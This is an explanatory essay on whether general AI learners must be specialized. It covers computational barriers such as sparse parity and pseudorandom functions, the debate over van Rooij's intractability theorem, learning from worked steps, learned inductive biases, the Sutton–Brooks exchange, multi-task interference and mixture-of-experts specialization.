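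Neural networks have trouble learning sparse parity even when every label is right. They usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the average error. This works when a partly correct rule makes fewer mistakes than a completely wrong one. In sparse parity, a rule that uses nine of the right sensors and one wrong one is right only half the time, no better than guessing.

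In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah calculated how little information the gradient carries in such cases. With 1.7 × 10^13 candidate rules, the gradient typically differs from one rule to another by about a four-millionth of its possible size. A learner would need to average over roughly 10^13 examples to detect a difference that small. Networks do learn parities of two or three sensors, because there are far fewer candidate rules.

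The algebraic method is narrow, since it assumes that the answer is a parity and is useless for most other rules. But a general system could include it among many other methods and check on fresh examples whether it works, as in cross-validation, so the method's narrowness does not show that efficient learners must be narrow.

### Short programs that look random

Cryptographers design functions with no such shortcut. A pseudorandom function is a short, fast program that uses a secret key to turn each input into an output. Without the key, no efficient procedure can distinguish its outputs from coin flips.

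No efficient program can learn such a function. If one could see some of the outputs and then predict others noticeably better than chance, anyone could use it to distinguish the function from coin flips by checking whether its predictions were right more than half the time. By definition, no efficient program can distinguish the two.

Yet the function has low Kolmogorov complexity. If the program and its 128-bit key take 10,000 bits together, Solomonoff's predictor would make at most about 10,000 mistakes, however many outputs it had to predict. A practical learner would go on guessing wrong half the time. Trying every key at 10^18 keys a second would take more than ten trillion years. A short description therefore guarantees that a modest amount of data is enough, but not that any learner can use the data in a reasonable time.

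Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist. Their existence would imply that P differs from NP, which means that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Most computer scientists believe this, and modern encryption depends on it.

If such functions exist, a practical general learner needs more than a preference for short programs. Specialization wouldn't help either, since a program devoted to one cipher would do no better than a general one unless its builder gave it the key. The robot can do all its housework without predicting encrypted messages, so the important question is whether the tasks people care about contain similar obstacles.

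### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that human behaviour is one such task. They claim to prove that no practical method can produce human-like AI by learning from examples of what people do.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has flawless records of human behaviour and can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. Each situation is a string of n bits, and in each one some of the possible behaviours count as human-like. Ingenia has to find a program of at most K bits that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If ten of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, chance is 1 per cent, and 1.1 per cent might be enough. Formally, the advantage over chance must be at least 1/n^d for some fixed d. The method may fail most of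 the time, as long as its probability of success meets a similar condition. They call this problem AI-by-Learning.

Their proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples that each consist of n bits and a yes-or-no label. It must decide whether some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does more than negligibly better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that, under standard assumptions, telling these cases apart is intractable despite the large gap between them.

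Suppose Ingenia had an efficient method. The solver could apply it to the examples, treating the bits as situations and the labels as behaviours, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. It would repeat this enough times to make bad luck unlikely. If the best program beat chance, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second. Ingenia's method would then solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such method exists.

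Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like only in undemanding tests. They extend this to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They argue that building the abilities separately wouldn't help, because an efficient way of combining them would itself be an efficient way of producing the whole. They also write that AI will remain wrong in exponentially many situations. But this is compatible with a low failure rate, since a program that fails in 0.1 per cent of 2^100 situations fails in about 2^90 of them.

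### Whose behaviour the theorem covers

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) accepts that the proof can work for arbitrary examples but denies that it shows anything about human beings. In the proof, the solver's examples can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learned human behaviour well might fail on examples from other sources, and then the solver couldn't use it.

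Guerzhoy uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as an illustration. The mathematics would stay the same if we replaced human behaviour with the correct labels for these photographs. The proof would then show that no practical method can learn to label them, but convolutional networks have done so since 2012. It would also rule out learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, a task that requires only one threshold.

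Guerzhoy traces the error to the symbol D, which stands for the distribution of human behaviour in the informal argument but for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently in the formal proof. If the examples can come from any such distribution, the theorem shows only that some efficiently computable functions, such as pseudorandom functions, can't be learned efficiently, which he notes has been well known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. The conclusion would be new and important if the examples had to come from people, but nobody has shown that Perfect-vs-Chance can be turned into a problem about human behaviour.

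Guerzhoy compares this to the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The general problem is NP-complete, but it is easy for formulas made of clauses with only two terms each. Showing that a particular formula belongs to a hard class therefore doesn't prove that the formula itself is hard.

Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a reliable lower bound on the difficulty of real engineering, because Ingenia has perfect data and can choose any method. Guerzhoy replies that these assumptions make Ingenia's task easier, but that requiring her method to work for every source of examples may make it harder.

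One could try to repair the proof by finding human behaviour that can't be learned, such as encryption, since a person with pencil and paper can carry out any algorithm. Guerzhoy answers that such behaviour may be easier to learn if the data include what the person writes down along the way. If the data leave out both this working and the secret key, prediction is impossible, but he regards that as an unnatural problem. Other people couldn't predict the encrypted message either, so a machine that failed to would be no less human-like.

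A repaired proof would also need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and account for learners whose biases happen to suit that behaviour. Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as it stands, though he doesn't claim that human behaviour is easy to learn, and he agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

The examples must come from a source that a computer can sample efficiently. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has treated this requirement as significant. Guerzhoy replies that sources unlike any human can still meet it, such as ones that mostly produce ungrammatical strings.

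The claim reappears in van Rooij and Guest's 2026 article *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, which doesn't discuss Guerzhoy's objection. They write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. According to the preprint, AI systems "cannot possibly approximate" human cognition in any reliable way, though AI may predict human performance on well-circumscribed tasks. The published version replaces "possibly" with "realistically" and limits the claim to domain-general cognition. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that even with astronomical resources, technology companies won't get close to human-level cognition. These statements all rest on the 2024 theorem, so the objection applies to them too.

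Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution in a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026). If physical processes produced people who use language, and producing such beings is intractable, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place on Earth. This is a reasonable challenge to the view that no feasible process can produce human-level intelligence. It is weaker against the claim about learning from examples, because evolution didn't imitate records of human behaviour.

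### Planning in the worst case

A robot that has learned how its world works still has to decide what to do, and that can be intractable too. Goldfeder and colleagues cite two results on planning as reasons to specialize. In 1994 Tom Bylander studied STRIPS, a planning language in which a state is a list of true-or-false facts. Each action requires certain facts to hold and makes others true or false. He proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

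Planning can be hard partly because the shortest plan can be exponentially long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Thirty discs take at least 1,073,741,823 moves, or about 2,000 years at one move a minute.

Most household planning is nothing like this. Suppose the robot has to rearrange 20 stacked pots, and the counter has room for all of them. It can put every pot on the counter and then build the required stacks, in at most 40 moves. Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved in 1992 that finding the smallest number of moves is NP-hard, but a householder would hardly notice a few extra moves.

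In 1998 Michael Littman, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk showed that many forms of probabilistic planning, where chance affects what happens, are intractable in the worst case under standard assumptions. Even evaluating one plan can be hard, because if each of 30 steps can turn out in two ways, there are about a billion possible courses of events. The robot could usually estimate the plan's chance of success to within one percentage point by simulating 10,000 of them at random, but finding a good plan among all the candidates can still be hard.

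Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't make planning impossible in practice. They argue that there is no reason to expect broad generality to take little computation, whereas a specialist can exploit the structure of its domain and avoid the worst cases. The claim about generality is right if "broad" means arbitrary environments. The claim about specialists is less reliable, because a narrow domain can still contain the worst cases. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, is PSPACE-complete.

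A general planner can also exploit structure. Many planning programs first solve a simplified problem in which actions never make a fact false. The program can easily determine whether this version has a solution by applying actions until no new facts appear. The solution then guides the search in the real problem. This method requires no knowledge of kitchens or warehouses, and it works well in some domains and badly in others. Worst-case theorems don't establish how often a general robot would encounter the domains where it works badly, so that has to be measured.

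### Learning from worked steps

Much of the difficulty of sparse parity disappears if the examples include the intermediate steps. Suppose each record gives the parity of the first two relevant sensors, then of the first three, and so on up to all ten. Each of these nine results combines just two values, so at each step the learner has to find the right pair among the 100 sensors and any earlier results. That makes 48,234 pairs to test over all nine steps, instead of 1.7 × 10^13 sets of ten sensors, and thirty examples are easily enough. Wrong labels also do much less damage, because the learner can find each pair by counting how often its parity matches the recorded result.

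In 2023 Eran Malach studied programs that predict the next symbol in a sequence from the symbols before it, as language models do. He showed that even a very simple predictor, based on weighted sums of the earlier symbols, can learn to approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, if the training data contain suitable intermediate steps. These steps break a long computation into simple operations, each of which is easy to learn separately. Malach calls the number of intermediate symbols a function needs its length complexity.

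Records of the intermediate steps can make even an encryption function learnable. The function is unpredictable only while those steps stay hidden. If the records show the values before and after each operation that uses the key, a learner may be able to work out the key bit by bit.

Goldfeder and colleagues object that such predictors' errors grow exponentially with the length of the output. If each step is right 99.9 per cent of the time and one mistake ruins the answer, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. But if the learner reduces its error to one in 100,000 steps, the chain succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The permitted error per step shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so long chains require greater accuracy but don't make learning intractable.

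In 2025 Nirmit Joshi, Gal Vardi and colleagues studied chains of steps in which one fixed rule produces every step. They found that the number of examples needed to learn the rule doesn't have to grow with the length of the chain. They also showed that a problem that is intractable for a learner given only questions and answers can become tractable when the learner also sees the steps.

The steps may also be rare in the training data. In 2025, Nikolaos Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues studied a parity problem in which only a small share of the training sequences contain the full working. A model trained only to predict the next symbol then needs extreme amounts of data or computation to solve the problem. A second stage of training, which rewards correct final answers, makes the problem much easier to learn. The model occasionally writes out the working and is right more often when it does,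 so it learns to do this more.

This means the builders supply their assumption about the domain through the training data rather than the learner's design. The predictor needs no built-in knowledge of alarms, ciphers or kitchens. But whoever wrote down the steps for the alarm already knew which ten sensors mattered, so the learner did not have to search among 1.7 × 10^13 possibilities.

Textbooks, proofs and computer programs contain many intermediate steps, but people have written down far fewer for skills they perform without knowing how, such as recognizing a face or keeping their balance. For a problem that nobody has solved, there may be no worked examples, and the learner has to find useful steps itself or manage without them. AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures without any human explanation of how to derive them from the sequence, so some difficult problems have patterns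 that a learner can find from answers. But its builders designed the network specifically for proteins.

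## Whether assumptions must be built in or can be learned

When people design a network specially for proteins, or write out the worked steps of a problem, they supply assumptions that make learning feasible. A learner might instead learn its assumptions from experience. The 2008 mailing-list writer considered this possibility and argued that a learner could never learn all of them this way.

### The regress

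A program can learn how to learn, and perhaps learn how to learn how to learn. But the writer pointed out that this series must start with a procedure the program did not learn, and held that this procedure permanently limits the program.

The first half of the argument is right. Suppose the household robot can revise both its rule for when to vacuum and its method of choosing such rules. It then needs a way to decide which methods to try and which did better. If it can revise that too, it needs a way to judge those revisions, and a finite program must start with some method it hasn't learned. That starting point can't be neutral, because if every possible task counts equally, success on earlier tasks is no evidence about later ones. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a critical chapter on the theory, also concludes that there is no "universal" learning method, Bayesian or otherwise.

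The second half, that the starting procedure is a permanent limit, holds for a hard bias but not for a soft one. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for Solomonoff's predictor. A builder can replace the predictor's weights for programs with almost any others a computer can calculate, and it stays universal as long as no program gets a weight of zero.

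The writer also argued that a program that rewrites itself must try a new rule to confirm that it helps, and can't prove that the methods it has never considered would be no better. This is true, but the robot doesn't need the best possible method. It can keep any change that improves its results on tasks it has held back for testing.

### Fifty bits of evidence

Suppose the robot's initial assumptions give the true rule a weight of 2^(−50), or about one in 10^15, and give the rest to rival rules. An observation that is twice as probable under the true rule as under its rivals doubles the odds in favour of the true rule, and so carries one bit of evidence. After 50 such observations, the true rule is about as probable as all its rivals combined, and after 60 it is about 1,000 times as probable. If the rivals predict the householder's yes-or-no answers no better than chance, 60 answers are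 enough. Rivals that nearly always agree with the true rule take longer to eliminate, but relying on them in the meantime also does less harm.

The amount of data needed is therefore hardly a limit, even with a very strong soft bias. But the calculation assumes that the robot is already tracking the true rule. If it has to find the rule by testing candidates blindly, it may need 2^50 trials, which take 13 days at a billion a second. With a weight of 2^(−100), the evidence required only doubles, but the search takes about 40 trillion years, which makes the bias practically permanent. So the writer's warning about exponential growth still applies to search time.

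But experience can shorten the search. Suppose the 50-bit rule consists of five parts of ten bits each, and the robot first meets simpler tasks that need only one part. It finds each part within 2^10 = 1,024 trials and stores it. If it stores eight parts in all, it can refer to each with three bits. The complete rule then takes 16 bits, three for each of its five parts and one to show that it is a list of stored parts. The robot needs at most 65,536 trials to find it, instead of about 10^15. Rules that use none of the stored parts become one bit longer and take twice as long to find, but the robot can still find all of them.

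The starting procedure in this example has no built-in knowledge of kitchens. The robot needs fewer trials because its tasks share parts and arrive in a helpful order. If it faced the five-part rule first, or if its tasks had nothing in common, it would still need 2^50 trials.

### Learning a bias from many tasks

Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011, first published in 2000) works out how much data a learner can save in this way. The learner starts with a family of hypothesis spaces, each a set of rules that represents one possible bias. Tasks arrive at random from a fixed distribution, which he calls the environment, and each comes with some examples. The learner chooses the space whose best rules make the fewest errors on average over these training tasks, and then uses only that space for new tasks.

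He applied the model to neural networks whose early layers compute a set of features for all tasks, while each task has a small output layer of its own. If the shared layers have W parameters and produce k features, and the network trains on n tasks, the number of examples it needs per task grows roughly as

k + W/n.

With 20 features and 100,000 shared parameters, a robot learning a single task would need about 100,000 examples, ignoring constants and the required accuracy. With 100 tasks it would need about 1,000 examples per task, and with 10,000 tasks only 30. Once it has good features, a new task takes about 20 examples.

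The robot must also train on enough tasks to find features that suit future ones. Baxter's theorem requires a number proportional to W, which would be about 100,000 tasks here, but he suspected that far fewer would be enough. He and Peter Bartlett trained a network that learned features with several hundred thousand parameters from only 400 Japanese characters. Those features were good enough to classify some 2,600 characters that the network had not been trained on.

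Baxter calls the tasks in an environment "related", but they don't have to concern the same subject. The model requires future tasks to come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and the family to include a space that is much smaller than the set of all rules but still contains good rules for most of the tasks. One of Baxter's examples is diagnosing many different diseases from the same laboratory tests. By this standard, spoiled milk and protein folding are related if one set of features works for both, which only experiments can establish.

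The guarantee covers only the average error across related tasks, so if the best rules in the chosen space have an average error of 2 per cent, up to a fifth of the tasks could still have errors of 10 per cent or more. A robot that learned its features in kitchens also has no guarantee on a fishing boat. And since it considers only the rules in its chosen space, it has learned a hard bias from experience. An assumption can therefore be both learned and permanent, unless the robot can choose a different space.

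Baxter also faced the regress, because the choice of family is itself an assumption, which he calls the learner's "hyper-bias". If no space in the family suits the environment, no amount of data will help. Although he admits that this may look like replacing one problem with an equally difficult one, he argues that the hyper-bias is often far easier to choose than the bias itself. For example, an engineer who can't say which features matter for recognizing characters can still say that some small set of features should exist, and supply a network large enough to contain it.

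This is a good answer about the engineer's knowledge, but Baxter deliberately left out the computation needed to search the family. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) takes his idea to its limit, with a learner that has a prior over universal priors and learns which of them to use. That learner is as incomputable as Solomonoff's predictor, which shows how serious the omission can be.

### Networks trained on invented data

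Builders can produce related tasks artificially. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presented TabPFN, a neural network trained on tables generated by a program. The program builds each table from a random network of causes and effects. During training, TabPFN sees some rows with their answers and predicts the answers for the others. After training on millions of these tables, it can take a real one, such as patients' test results with some diagnoses known, and predict the missing answers in a single pass without changing its parameters.

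TabPFN learns to approximate the predictions of an ideal Bayesian reasoner whose prior is the program that generated its training tables, according to *From keypoints to classifications*, a study that used the network to screen people's posture. The standard version has never trained on a real table, according to *Fast activity prediction of chemically modified siRNAs via structure-based energy calculations*. Its developers nevertheless reported that it beat all earlier methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows. On classification tasks, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest rivals tuned for four hours.

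The advantage isn't universal. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports that older methods do as well on medical records. TabPFN is also designed for small tables, so *A systematic evaluation of in-context learning in large language models* left it out of an antibody test with 813,878 training examples.

Some of TabPFN's assumptions are built in. Its design guarantees that the order of rows and columns makes no difference, a hard bias that is correct for most tables. People also wrote the program that generates its training tables. But they described what tables in general are like, not medicine, aviation or advertising. This took far less knowledge of each subject than the 2008 writer thought necessary, and the network can use that description in any field that keeps small tables.

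Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to assume even less. They trained networks on the output of random programs in a small general-purpose language, with limits on each program's length and running time. A network that predicts such sequences as well as possible behaves like a limited version of Solomonoff's predictor. Most of the computation happens during training, so the finished network can predict without running any programs. Random programs rarely print anything interesting, but the researchers obtained 137 times as many interesting programs by drawing them from a better distribution.

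In one test they used artificial sources in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier symbols. The largest networks matched the best possible predictor for these sources, which is known, across 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols each. These networks had trained on sources of the same kind, so the test shows that training can produce nearly ideal predictions within a known class. The more important result for general intelligence is that large networks trained on program output also did well on other kinds of task, and that larger networks did better than smaller ones.

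Training on artificial data also seems to help with human language. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), small language models were trained first on abstract data generated by simple procedures, such as sorting, and then on ordinary text or computer code. They outperformed models trained only on the text or code, and needed relatively little abstract data to do so. Training on the union of sets helped with both text and code, whereas sorting helped only with text, so even a bias learned from meaningless data can suit one domain better than another.

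A trained network only approximates the ideal predictor, and a small approximation error can turn a soft bias into something close to a hard one. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a network whose total loss on its training distribution is at most η bits above the ideal predictor's. In a world with weight w, the ideal predictor's total squared error is at most roughly log₂(1/w), but the network's can be larger by about η/w. If w = 2^(−50) and η = 0.001, the ideal predictor's error is at most roughly 50, while the network's can be about 10^12.

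If a network guesses blindly in situations that almost never come up in training, its average error barely rises. But in a world where those situations are normal, it may keep guessing for around a trillion steps, while the ideal predictor would have learned what to predict after a few dozen. Averaged over all worlds, weighted as in training, the extra error is less than η, which may explain how a system can have excellent average scores and still fail badly in unusual cases. Li and Teng say they used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs in this October 2026 preprint, and that they checked and revised them all.

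They also describe how to reduce the penalty for a neglected family of worlds. If one per cent of the training sequences come from that family, its penalty falls to roughly 100η, or 0.1 in this example, however rare the family was before. But someone has to decide which neglected worlds matter, and that decision requires an assumption about the domain.

### What animals are born with

Many animals can walk, hide or find food soon after birth, with little time to learn. Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. He says animals are born with highly structured connections between their neurons, which lets them learn fast. This supports the 2008 writer's view that an efficient learner starts with strong assumptions.

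The size of the genome limits how detailed those assumptions can be. The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome can hold about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, by a common estimate, 10^14 connections. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so a list of only the target of each connection would need about 3.7 × 10^15 bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold even if all of it were used for the list.

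The roundworm species that biologists have studied most has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. A list of the connections' targets would take 63,000 bits, a tiny part of the worm's genome of 200 million bits. The worm's genome could in principle specify every connection, but the human genome has to rely on general rules for growing a brain, and the details must come from somewhere else.

Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck". *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* models it with two nested loops: evolution adjusts a small genome, and learning adjusts the large network that the genome produces. The results suggest that the bottleneck favours simple circuit patterns that an animal can reuse and adapt when its surroundings change. A limit on how much a builder can specify may therefore make the built-in assumptions more general. Still, 750 megabytes can hold a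 great deal of specific knowledge, and we can't tell from the genome's size how much of it is about faces, snakes or falling.

Evolution also bears on the regress, because an animal's ancestors acquired the assumptions it is born with through copying, random variation and selection. That procedure contains no knowledge of eyes or predators. Small improvements survived and later ones built on them, much as the robot built its rule from stored parts. Evolution therefore didn't have to try every possible sequence, which would take about 10^301 attempts for a stretch of just 500 DNA letters. The 2008 writer could reply that evolution took billions of years and an immense number of lives, far more than any engineer has available.

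People rely heavily on assumptions even in a task that evolution never prepared them for. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) altered a simple game's appearance to hide different kinds of visual information. Players solved the original in about two minutes, but some altered versions took them more than 20. The assumptions that mattered most were general ones, such as that a scene consists of objects and that things that look alike behave alike.

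The experiment supports both sides. Players became ten times slower without the cues their assumptions depend on, so those assumptions do save a great deal of experience. But the most valuable ones were very broad and would be just as useful in a kitchen or a forest. The players also already had visual experience, so the experiment can't show which assumptions they were born with and which they had learned.

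### Sutton and Brooks

In March 2019 two researchers disagreed about how much knowledge AI builders should put in by hand. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from the history of the field that building in human knowledge helps at first but eventually holds progress back. Researchers had put their understanding of chess into programs, but a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Go followed the same course about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that builders should supply only general methods of search and learning, and let those methods discover facts about space, objects and symmetries.

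The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied six days later, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that human design had moved elsewhere rather than vanished. People designed the structure of convolutional networks, one of deep learning's most celebrated successes, to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in a picture. Brooks estimated that learning this from examples would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network's layout, arrange its training and label its examples, and he called it "sleight of hand" to leave out this work when claiming that machines learn by themselves.

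Brooks gave the example of a network for self-driving cars that lacked the right assumption and mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognize red in almost any light. The network had no such ability built in, and tens of millions of training images weren't enough for it to learn one. A builder could collect and label more images, but Brooks regards that as another way of putting the knowledge in.

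Brooks is right that the work moves, but where it moves affects how general the system can be. Rules about openings and endgames are useless outside chess. A program that learns by playing against itself needs only the rules of the game, so its builders can use the same method for Go. The structure of a convolutional network is useful for almost any photograph. As a commenter on Brooks's post noted, the difficulty in building in such assumptions is ruling out incorrect solutions without also ruling out correct ones.

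Whether a built-in assumption is worth having also depends on how much data there is. In Goldblum and colleagues' comparison, the convolutional network did better on small collections of photographs, while the larger ViT, which has far fewer built-in assumptions about neighbouring pixels, did better on a large one. The difference in size between the networks may explain part of this, but the pattern suggests that Brooks's advice suits builders who are short of data or computing power, while Sutton's suits those who expect plenty of both.

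In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that language models are a good example of his lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they also take in much human knowledge from text. This is close to Brooks's complaint that the knowledge had moved into the training data. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

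In an essay published the same month, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks applied his argument to robot hands. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from data that engineers had first put into a suitable form, using techniques developed over many years. Nobody has a comparable way of recording touch, so he doubts that robots will learn to use their hands by watching videos of people. If he is right, the builders of the household robot will have to design its sense of touch before the robot can learn how firmly to hold an egg.

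## Whether breadth costs performance in current AI systems

If a household robot that has learned to hold an egg must also learn to fold laundry, the new task takes data, computation and memory that could have gone into the old one. For this reason, Goldfeder and colleagues think a system that predicts how proteins fold and also folds laundry is very unlikely to beat a specialist at either task, unless it specializes internally.

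### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose engineers have 1,000 hours for robot practice. A laundry specialist spends all of them on laundry. A generalist that splits them evenly between laundry and dishes can match the specialist at laundry only if its 500 hours with dishes improve its laundry skills as much as another 500 hours of laundry would.

A householder who needs both jobs done would compare one general robot with 2,000 hours of practice to two specialists with 1,000 hours each. The generalist then has as much laundry practice as the laundry specialist, so any difference in performance comes from having one network do both jobs.

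Either comparison should also hold fixed the computation used in training and the cost of each use. A generalist with ten times as many parameters might fold shirts better than the specialist but be too expensive to run to be worth buying. Most published comparisons control few of these factors. They usually compare finished products, and companies rarely publish how much data and computation went into their largest models. An unequal comparison is still informative if the winner had fewer resources. But if a generalist wins with more resources, they may have made up for performance it lost by being broad.

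### When tasks interfere with each other

Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, which researchers call negative transfer. The usual explanation is that the tasks need conflicting changes to the shared weights. Training normally reduces a weighted sum of the tasks' errors, so each step combines their gradients. *CRLoMTL* (2026) gives the standard test for a conflict: multiply the matching entries of two gradients and add up the results. If the total is negative, a step that helps one task harms the other.

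For example, suppose laundry and dishes share two weights, and their gradients are (3, 1) and (−2, 1). The total is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5, so they conflict. A small step based on laundry alone reduces the laundry error at a rate of 3² + 1² = 10 but increases the dishes error at a rate of 5. A small step based on the sum of the gradients, (1, 2), reduces the laundry error at a rate of only 5 and leaves the dishes error unchanged.

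*The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) traces this explanation to work by Ozan Sener and Vladlen Koltun in 2018 and by Tianhe Yu and colleagues in 2020. Engineers have since developed remedies such as balancing gradient sizes or choosing steps that limit the damage to the worst-affected task.

Conflicting gradients don't explain every case, though. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) reports negative transfer in networks that predict both the electrical resistivity and the hardness of alloys. The researchers expected the two tasks' gradients to conflict, so they measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is −1 for opposite directions and 0 for a right angle. The average was −0.0002, with a spread of 0.028. This is indistinguishable from zero, although they describe it as possibly a slight conflict.

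The balance of the data seems to have mattered more. The ratios in the paper imply about 800 hardness samples throughout, while the number of resistivity samples varied. The network explained 83 per cent of the variation in hardness with 1,000 resistivity samples, 87 per cent with 5,000, and only 76 per cent with 25,000. Hardness samples made up 44 per cent of the smallest dataset and 3 per cent of the largest. If every sample counted equally in training, the largest dataset may have fitted the network mostly to resistivity. Engineers can often correct this by giving the rarer task more weight.

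In other cases there is little conflict to correct. *TRINITY* (2026) describes a video model with three training tasks whose gradients conflicted at first but soon became nearly perpendicular. A method for aligning them made almost no difference. So how much an extra task reduces performance depends on which tasks a network combines and in what proportions.

### Experts that don't divide by subject

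Large language models increasingly contain separate parts for different inputs. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers have a set of small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Goldfeder and colleagues regard this design as an admission that breadth requires specialization. If they are right, we might expect one expert for biology, another for law and so on.

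Researchers have mostly found that experts do not specialize in a single subject. For each expert, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, identified the 20 text features that best predicted when the router would choose it, then grouped those features by meaning. If an expert were devoted to one subject, all its features would fall into one group. On average, each expert's features fell into 11.3 groups in one layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in a layer of OLMoE, another open model, compared with about 16.6 for random features. Each expert therefore has some thematic unity but handles many unrelated subjects.

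Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that unrelated subjects rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without much confusion. The second is that training usually penalizes uneven use of the experts, so if the network is trained on text about only a few subjects at a time, the router has to spread each subject over many experts to keep their use even.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describe the experts as specialists in small operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Models also differ in how many of their experts favour one language. According to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), 73 per cent of the experts in a Nemotron model showed no marked preference between Hebrew and English, but 56 per cent of those in a Qwen model did. Subjects may also separate at the level of individual neurons,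 since *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that neurons important for only one subject tend to cluster in particular experts.

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) provides more direct evidence, because it made experts specialize by subject and measured the effect. It compared two models of the same design, trained on the same trillion tokens, each with 128 experts per layer and eight active for any token. The standard model's router chose experts for each token separately, while the EMO model's router had to choose experts for all the tokens in a document from one shared pool. Documents usually stick to one subject, so groups of experts came to specialize in subjects such as mathematics or code without anyone labelling the documents.

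This made the model easier to divide. When the researchers kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, EMO's scores fell by about one percentage point and the standard model's by about ten. But specialization by subject didn't improve the complete model, which scored 0.8 to 1.9 points below the standard model on four of five groups of tests and 0.4 points above it on the other.

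Wang and colleagues also trained a standard mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary model on the same 130 billion tokens, with the same number of parameters active for each token. The mixture-of-experts model scored 37.5 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, and the ordinary model scored 33.0 per cent. Because data and computation per token were roughly equal, the result suggests that a broad model benefits from having more total parameters to store what it learns. It doesn't suggest that each subject needs its own set of parameters.

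How these results bear on Goldfeder and colleagues' prediction depends on what "specialization" means in its "unless" clause. If any division of labour inside a network qualifies, almost no successful general system could contradict the prediction. If the labour has to be divided by subject, the prediction is testable, and the standard model in this experiment did well with little division of that kind.

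### Proteins and chess

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, and general language models haven't replaced it. But AlphaFold has become broader since 2021. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs presented in *Nature* in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Its developers reported that it was more accurate than many programs built for only one of these problems. The same chemistry governs all of these problems, so covering them together doesn't seem to have made AlphaFold 3 less accurate.

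A program that predicts protein structures may not need a design specific to proteins, either. In 2025 researchers at Apple presented SimpleFold, which uses standard transformer layers like those in language models. They reported results competitive with the leading programs. They trained it only on proteins, partly on structures that earlier programs had predicted. This fits Goldfeder and colleagues' view that builders will need less knowledge of a domain but will still gain by concentrating on it.

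Chess is a better test of general models because they can play it without additional equipment. ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* puts a version of Gemini 4 released in November 2026 first among language models, with a rating of 2243, a strong amateur level. The estimate comes from only 13 games, so its 95 per cent range runs from 2038 to 2449. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is rated 1996 after 61 games. Eubos, a conventional chess engine that helps to calibrate the ratings, won 63 of its 64 games and drew the other.

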